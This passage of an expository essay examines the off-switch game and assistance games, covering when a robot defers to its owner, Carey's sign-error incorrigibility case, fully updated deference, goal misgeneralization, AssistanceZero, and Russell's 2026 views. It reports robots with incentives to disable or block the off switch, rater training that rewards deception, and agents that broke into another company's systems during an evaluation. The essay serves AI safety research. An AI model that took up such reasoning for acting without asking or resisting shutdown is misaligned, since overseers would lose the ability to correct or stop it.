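The robot's tolerance for human error depends on how unsure it is. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the game to any belief about U and any pattern of human error. On its approach, waiting is better than acting when the owner's correct presses of the off switch prevent more harm than her mistaken presses lose in benefit. If she errs with probability e in both directions, the condition is (1 − e) × L > e × G, where L is the expected harm from acting and G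 is the expected benefit. In the first hotel example this is 8(1 − e) > 18e, so the robot still waits for an owner who is wrong 30 per cent of the time. When U lies between −10 and 90, it waits only if she is wrong less than about 1.2 per cent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. She allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)),

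where a larger β means that she is more reliable. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

Here π′, the slope of π, measures how strongly her decision responds to U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decision depends on U, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random.

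If β is 0.1, the human wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 27 per cent of the time and an action worth 30 about 5 per cent of the time. Suppose the robot's estimate of the action's value has a mean of 10. If its standard deviation σ is also 10, Δ is about −1.3 and the robot acts without asking. If σ is 20, Δ is about 2.1 and the robot waits.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making every robot extremely uncertain. They simulated a designer who builds a robot for customers with varying tastes, each of whom gives the robot a noisy estimate of U. The robot was most valuable when its uncertainty was exactly what the evidence justified. An overconfident robot is hard to correct. More uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, because an underconfident robot can't work out which action to propose. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions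 to choose from.

Neth questions whether the robot would value information at all. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved a general theorem that free information never hurts, but it assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid free evidence, because evidence can mislead. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable, so a sensible robot would doubt its own updating.

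These points matter little in the basic game. Waiting yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is at least as good as the alternatives whatever U is, and the switch works however badly the robot updates its beliefs. Even a robot that considered only the worst case would have no reason to bypass its owner. The points matter more when the owner's answer is unreliable evidence, and Neth points out that a noisy microphone is enough to make it unreliable. If the robot mistakes yes for no and no for yes 5 per cent of the time, and U lies between −10 and 90, waiting is worth 38.45, while booking at once is worth 40.

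### Mistakes in the robot's own design

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens when the programmers have made an error. In his example, an action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. A safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and calculates the action's value as 2 + 52θ. When θ is 1, the action is worth −50 to the human, but the faulty robot values it at 54.

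Nothing she says can help, because the action scores higher than the safe alternative under the faulty formula whether θ is 0 or 1. This happens in 5 per cent of cases and lowers the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the other cases can add, since none is worth more than 2. Giving her an off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't change the result. The robot is uncertain about θ but not about the formula, which contains the mistake.

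If the programmers instead hard-code the robot to shut down on command, she can recommend the safe action and switch off any robot that does something else, which is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot would still have an incentive to keep her from using the switch. Giving robots a large reward for shutting down also fails, because then the working robots shut down too and nobody gets anything. Carey would like a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a robot that has no incentive to remove it.

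Carey accepts that the theorem applies if the prior and the reward function are free of errors, but people want an off switch in case either contains errors.

A wrong model of the human causes a similar problem. Suppose the hotel robot believes that its owner errs 40 per cent of the time, although she never does. Waiting is really worth 18, but the robot values it at 0.6 × 18 − 0.4 × 8 = 7.6 and so books without asking.

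Russell responds to such worries by proposing a weak prior that rules nothing out. This meets part of Carey's objection, because evidence can raise the probability of the truth as long as the robot gives it some probability at the start. But a broad prior over preferences can't repair a sign error in the formula or a false account of how preferences produce choices. With a false account, more evidence may only make the robot surer of the wrong conclusion. Carey adds that reasoning over all possible worlds and all possible values is intractable, so real systems will rely on shortcuts, each of which can introduce more errors.

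A prior can also be badly lopsided without excluding the truth, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* has a positive result for this case. A human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the human wants one of two shapes. The robot assumes that she plays as if she were alone. Placing a block at the side is her only good move if she wants the first shape, but one of two equally good moves if she wants the second. Seeing that move therefore doubles the robot's odds on the first shape, raising its probability from b to 2b/(1 + b). If she wants the first shape but b is below one third, the new probability is still below one half, and she cannot stop the robot from building the second.

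A robot that expects the human to choose her moves to inform it reads the side block as a signal for the first shape and becomes certain after one move, whatever probability it started with. The paper proves that a single round of such reasoning, in which each player anticipates the other, gives the best possible play in games where every goal has its own signalling action and the human loses nothing by signalling. The proof applies in the limit where both players are perfectly rational. "Corrigible" in the title means that the human can steer the robot to any goal on its list. The model contains no off switch, and the result does not cover goals missing from the list.

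### A robot that has learned all it can

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that in their game the human's decision is the only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has made a similar but broader objection, which he calls the problem of fully updated deference.

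In the hotel example, if the robot can discover U by studying its owner, acting on what it learns is worth 18, the same as asking her. If she answers wrongly 5 per cent of the time, asking is worth 0.95 × 18 − 0.05 × 8 = 16.7, and the robot does better by acting without asking. Once it has learned everything it can, it gains nothing by asking for her consent. Yudkowsky argues that a robot that could foresee this would already have a reason to resist being switched off.

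The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022; CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley) illustrates the objection with a machine that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and unsure only about the colour. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to ask about the colour, but no reason to let anyone stop it from making paperclips.

One reply is that a robot that really knew our preferences would do what we want, including letting its owner switch it off if the owner valued being able to. This reply is sufficient if the robot's beliefs end up true, because losing the incentive to defer then does no harm. But it fails if the robot ends up confident and wrong, and people may be unable to tell which kind of robot they have built.

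Russell replied in the 2022 post that the paperclip machine has a prior that gives zero probability to everything people actually want, which no designer should allow. He added that a slightly wrong prior need not be a disaster. If the machine settled on a utility function that gave people 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had, they would probably still do far better than by their own efforts. That is fair, but a formula that looks nearly right may fail to deliver that much of the value. The machine that maximized x left out only one variable, y, and it drove the true value, √(xy), to zero.

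Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule anyone now knows how to write would settle far from human values. He also argued that even a perfect rule would only produce a machine that does the right thing unaided, and people still couldn't correct it if they had made a mistake in the rule. His first point is a prediction, which the exchange doesn't prove. The second follows from the mathematics, because Δ falls to zero as the uncertainty runs out. As the 2022 post concludes, the two men seem to disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence would correct.

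Russell also argued that "keep observing" is itself an action to which the theorem applies. Unless the robot is certain that people would let it keep watching, it should ask, and if watching is guaranteed to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about. This argument works for a robot that is still unsure and trusts people's judgement, but not for one that is already sure they would be making a mistake by stopping it.

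Another reply is that the robot never finishes learning, because people's preferences keep changing. This answers the assumption that the robot will one day have nothing left to learn, but it doesn't correct a wrong prior or a wrong model of the human. Changing preferences also give the robot a reason to keep observing people, but not necessarily to let them switch it off, since it might be able to track the changes just by watching. The original assistance game also treats preferences as fixed, so a robot built to that definition could mistake a change of mind for an error.

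### When the human and the machine see different things

Even with a correct prior, a rational human and free questions, a machine may do better not to ask. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, give the example of an assistant that has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values for her, and not running it is worth 0:

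| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing the type of code. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is +2. The expected value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code. She can then infer from being asked that the code is modern, and she agrees only on version 2.0. This raises the expected value to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

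Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the human knows everything the machine knows, and that never asking is optimal if the machine knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, sensible-looking remedies, such as showing the human more, can make the machine ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the human sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the expected value rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant now runs one type of code without asking.

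By construction, skipping the question makes the human better off according to the payoffs in the table. Garber and colleagues are still concerned, because a payoff function may leave out some of what she cares about. The missing information is about the code and the computer, so neither a broader prior nor changing preferences would help. Communication would help, because if the assistant tells her which type of code it has, she can make the right choice every time, for an expected value of 2, and always asking is optimal again. That message takes only one bit, whereas a machine running a power grid would have far more to report than its operators could take in. Garber and colleagues show that expanding a channel can make a machine ask less often if the channel is still too small.

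## Has AI research left the standard model?

In 2019 Russell was writing mainly about machines that plan towards a goal someone has given them. The leading systems of 2026 are large language models, neural networks that produce text, including computer code and commands to other programs, one word or word fragment at a time. Their developers still work within the standard model, because they choose an objective for each stage of training and a computer optimizes it. The finished system fits Russell's description less well, because nobody wrote a goal into it and its goals, if it has any, can't be reliably identified by examining it.

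### Who fixes a language model's objective?

Developers start with a network that has billions of adjustable numbers and a huge collection of text. For each position in the text, the network gives every possible next word a probability, and the training adjusts the numbers to reduce the average of

−log P(next word | the words before it).

If the text reads "happy birthday" and the network gave "birthday" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it is 0.11. *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023), prepared for a US Senate subcommittee, describes two further phases in the making of ChatGPT. First, pairs of paid people acted out conversations, one as the user and the other as a polite and helpful machine, and the network learned to imitate them. Then thousands of people ranked possible answers. The system learned a measure of quality from these rankings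 and could use it to improve.

In the usual version of this last phase, a second network called a reward model gives each answer a score r. Developers fit the scores by assuming that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

A lead of 2 points means that raters should prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests.

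| Stage | What the training tries to raise | Who fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Probability of the next word | Engineers, who choose the formula |
| Imitating example conversations | Probability of the example replies | Engineers, and the people who write the examples |
| Human ratings | Score from the reward model | Raters, through their rankings |
| Checkable tasks | Checks passed | Engineers, who write the checks |

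The ratings stage comes closest to Russell's new model, because it treats human behaviour as evidence of what people want. But it reduces that evidence to a single reward function, which the training optimizes as if it were correct. A robot in an assistance game would stay uncertain about what the person it is helping wants, and would keep learning from them. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025), which Russell co-wrote, argues that training an assistant to produce single replies that raters score highly discourages it from asking clarifying questions or hedging. Such training also rewards deception when the raters are easy to fool. Training on checkable tasks is a purer case of the standard model. If the tests don't cover something the user cares about, the training doesn't reward the network for getting it right.

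Russell argued that a trained machine may be unable to question an objective that it doesn't represent. Language models complicate this point because the text they learn from includes descriptions of how developers train language models, so a chatbot can explain reward models and list the ways they go wrong. In an assistance game, though, the robot's belief about θ determines what it does, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that the doubts a language model can express have any such influence on its actions. Russell's point therefore still applies to these systems, though it needs rewording.

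### Learning goals from people who have them

Russell came to think that language models do not fit the standard model. In a talk for the research organization FAR.AI, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, he says that they "are not optimizing a fixed objective", which he thinks makes matters worse.

His argument starts from the fact that people write to achieve things. A journalist wants to keep the reader's attention, a candidate wants votes, and someone writing a love letter may want to get married. These goals guide the choice of each word. A network that learns to reproduce those choices will probably learn something like the goals too, since they are the simplest explanation for the text. In his testimony, Russell compares the goals to languages. A network trained on several languages learns a separate mode for each, and it may likewise learn one for each human purpose, which something in a conversation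 can then activate.

Russell's example is a February 2023 conversation between the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose and "Sydney", an early version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Sydney declared its love for Roose, urged him to leave his wife and kept returning to the subject when he tried to talk about garden rakes.

Some human goals would do no harm in a machine. In *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, a talk from spring 2023, Russell distinguishes common goals from indexical ones, which are tied to the person who has them. Mitigating climate change is a common goal, because everyone benefits no matter who does it. Drinking coffee is indexical, because if Russell wants coffee, a robot that drinks it has not helped him. Ruling the universe is also indexical, and giving a machine that goal would be a much more serious mistake.

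Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could easily have their robot make coffee for a person instead of wanting coffee itself, because they wrote its objective. Nobody writes that kind of objective for a network trained on text in which millions of people call themselves "I". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the network learns to continue the writing of every type of person in its training text, including some who would use deception to gain freedom or preserve themselves if they were in an AI system's position.

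The Sydney episode is weaker evidence than Russell suggests. It shows that a chatbot could stick to one line of behaviour for pages, but not that it wanted anything once the conversation was over. Microsoft dealt with the problem by limiting conversations to five prompts and then clearing the memory. A faithful imitation of ordinary people should be about as dangerous as ordinary people are. Russell's argument is stronger for a system that picks up a personal goal from text and then becomes much more capable through reinforcement learning. Developers hope that the later stages of training also turn the model towards the user's goals. Russell (2023) argues in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a Senate forum that December, that nobody can determine which human-like objectives these systems have or when something might activate them.

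### Goals that nobody specified

Russell had changed his mind about where dangerous objectives come from. In his 2022 essay *If We Succeed*, he wrote that they would be "ones that we ourselves have inserted", rejecting the idea that a machine must become conscious and invent its own purposes before it can do harm. In July 2023 he told senators that language models may be forming their own objectives, and that this is worse than the King Midas problem because we don't know what those objectives are.

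Others had already made a broader criticism that doesn't depend on imitation. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that people misread what reward does in reinforcement learning. After an action, the algorithm adjusts the network in proportion to the reward, strengthening whatever computation led to a rewarded action. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The training strengthens habits such as recognizing rubbish and grabbing it, but the robot doesn't necessarily care about the button, or about the reward function an engineer had in mind.

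*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) showed how this can go wrong even when the reward is right. In one experiment, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, and during training it could watch an expert do so. It learned to follow the expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner and collected penalties, though it could still navigate well. In training, following the expert had earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in the right order, so the reward did not favour one over the other.

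This criticism applies to both Russell's toy calculation about the coffee robot and his remedy. The calculation finds the best plan for a given reward function, but a trained network may be pursuing something else, for which disabling the human may or may not be useful. Even if engineers specify the right assistance game, a network trained to play it may learn a habit that looks like assistance in training but differs from it elsewhere.

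Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, still describes the danger much as Russell did in 2022. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports his view that present systems mainly aim to achieve whatever goal people give them, and that they may derive subgoals that lead them to want to get rid of people. On this account, the unintended subgoal follows from a goal that someone supplied.

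Recent incidents don't clearly favour either account. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a security evaluation. The agents seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the evaluation calculated their scores. That partly supports Russell, since people had set up the scoring and the agents were paying attention to it. It fits less well with Turner's expectation that trained agents will mostly not care about reward for its own sake. But nobody had told the agents to investigate the scoring, and an agent that only wanted to do the task as its examiners intended could also have had a reason to investigate it. The agents' behaviour therefore leaves their goals ambiguous, a problem that machines also face when they try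 to infer people's goals from behaviour.

A few weeks later OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, tests had shown that the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. If raters or automatic checks had rewarded the model for appearing to succeed, the objective was at fault, as Russell would expect. If the deception came from imitating people or from a habit that happened to work in training, a better objective might not have prevented it. Developers need to know the cause because the remedies differ.

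### Making assistance games practical

For years the new model was not a practical alternative, because nobody could solve sizable assistance games. Even in the small example with three actions and ten values of θ, the coordinator who plans for both players had to compare 59,049 rules at each step. Malik and colleagues, including Russell, removed this obstacle in 2018. Because the human knows everything in the game, the planner can work out the human's best action for each value of θ separately. For a given robot plan, this requires checking only 10 × 3 = 30 combinations. This exponential saving made larger games solvable, but they were still far from realistic.

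Laidlaw and colleagues studied a much larger problem in a version of the video game Minecraft. A human wants to build a particular house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each of which can hold one of ten types of block, counting air. The assistant can't see the plan, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier research. The pair gains 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

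A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, produced an assistant that hardly helped, because building nothing scored best until it had learned to predict what the human wanted. An assistant that is right with probability p scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average for each block, which is positive only if p is above one half. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, but warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might then gain by keeping the human from building.

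The researchers' own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible moves. One part of its network estimates which type of block the human wants in each cell, another predicts the human's next action, and the search uses both to plan the assistant's actions. To train it, the researchers built a simulated human from 18 recorded sessions with five people. They combined imitation of those people with planning, because models that only planned built much faster than people do and models that only imitated built too slowly.

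They compared the result with two assistants made in ways that resemble the early stages of language-model training:

| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the human will do | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house alone and with different assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed that it learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the human broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

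This is the best evidence so far that assistance games can work outside toy problems, but AssistanceZero had an advantage in the comparison. It could practise at length with a simulated partner, while the imitator had only nine recorded sessions with an expert assistant to learn from. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test the full method that uses human ratings, because it is hard to rate a single move such as a step to the left. The task was also easier because the designers had fixed what counts as helping with a house, so the assistant only had to work out which house the human wanted.

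One result bears on Turner's criticism. When the researchers switched off the search after training, the assistant did just as well, because the network had learned to act helpfully without planning from its explicit estimate of the goal at each step. This saves computing time, but it means the assistant's behaviour in an unfamiliar situation depends on the habits the network has learned, as with other trained networks.

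*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, from July 2026, offers guarantees instead of experiments. In its version of the game, the human's preference may change from round to round, and both players learn as they go. The benchmark is 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of what the best pair of fixed policies would have earned. Over T rounds, the players' total shortfall from this benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks roughly as 1/T^(1/4). Ignoring constants, that average is 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after 100 million. If the players share a code at the start, the total shortfall grows more slowly, roughly as √T. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 63 per cent unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

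The assumptions are strong. The human has to follow a particular learning algorithm, and the assistant sees the true reward after every round, which a real assistant usually can't. The sequence of preferences is also fixed before play begins, so the assistant cannot influence what the human will want. This excludes the manipulation that worries Russell in social media.

Laidlaw and colleagues offer a plan for language models in which each message in a conversation would count as an action and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play a person who wants the task done, while another, which can see the description, would judge at the end whether the assistant had done it. The assistant would gain by asking questions, because its reward would depend on the whole conversation. It would also gain less by fooling the simulated person, because the judge would not rely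 on that person's opinion. For programming, hidden tests could serve as the judge.

The plan would correct a fault in training on single replies. But the judge and the list of tasks would still be a fixed objective in training, and a capable assistant might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The simulated people would also have to behave like real ones, who don't always know at the start what they want.

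### What developers say they want

OpenAI's stated aims have moved closer to Russell's. In October 2026 the company reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it said that models should serve what people value and treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of that. An instruction is therefore evidence of what people value, as in Russell's third principle, rather than the objective itself, as in the standard model. A model that followed the document would have grounds to question a Midas-like request. OpenAI also sets firm boundaries and requires human oversight, whatever the user prefers, so it does not rely only on the model's reading of people.

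A document of this kind states an aim, and developers still need a training method that achieves it. In his testimony, Russell mentioned one such method, Anthropic's "constitutional AI", in which a language model criticizes and ranks its own possible answers according to principles written in English. He noted that nothing guarantees these rankings match people's. Once the rankings become a training signal, they are also another fixed objective for the network to optimize, and the network may satisfy it without acquiring the attitude that the principles describe. OpenAI is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter. The Model Spec also has no counterpart to a prior over θ, so no calculation shows when a model is uncertain enough to defer.

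### Russell's position in 2026

An assistance game needs a component that can carry out such a calculation, and in 2022 Russell expected AI to develop in a way that would provide one. He thought it likely that within ten years the field would move back from end-to-end deep learning, in which a single network learns the whole task from data, to systems with separate parts and explicit knowledge, based on logic and probability. These systems would use deep learning mainly to process raw perception. His reasons included the unreliability of neural networks, their need for enormous amounts of data, and the advantage of being able to inspect what a system knows. He pointed to Waymo's self-driving cars as an example.

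So far the field has moved in the opposite direction. The leading systems are still large networks trained end to end, and they can do much that Russell doubted they could. In 2023 he wrote that language models had difficulty devising complex plans and couldn't reliably add long numbers. They now prove hard theorems and carry out programming projects that last for days. He was partly right, because many of the models use explicit tools such as proof checkers, which supply some of the rigour he wanted. But these tools check the work and don't represent the user's preferences. His forecast still has more than five years left.

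In an October 2026 interview with The Information, Russell said of the scrapping of GPT-6.1 Astra, "I think it's about time." According to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the interview, he regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014. He says it leads people to think the solution is a machine that knows exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He made the same objection in his 2023 talk, saying that the word "alignment" suggests aligning the machine once and then letting it go. He expects machines always to be uncertain about human preferences, partly because people have never faced many of the choices that might arise.

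In the interview Russell still blamed the standard model, using King Midas as his example. This is hard to reconcile with his remark that language models don't optimize a fixed objective, unless he was referring to how people use them. A developer or user who gives an agent a goal and leaves it to work alone is treating it as a standard-model machine, whatever goals it may have absorbed from its training text.

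He also criticized a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow the development of AI, and called for compulsory state certification before release, as with passenger aircraft. That would be difficult because, as he conceded in testimony in 2023, nobody knows how to write a safety criterion that would exclude only the systems that threaten humanity's existence. That December he therefore proposed starting with a few "red lines". Developers would have to prove, for example, that a system will not copy itself or break into other computers. Cheng's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes a similar goal in Russell's February 2025 talk in Oxford, which was to have systems whose actions people can bound and control with mathematical guarantees. Nobody can yet give such guarantees for a large language model, but Russell sees an advantage in asking for them anyway, because developers would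 have to do more research on making their systems predictable and controllable before they could sell them.
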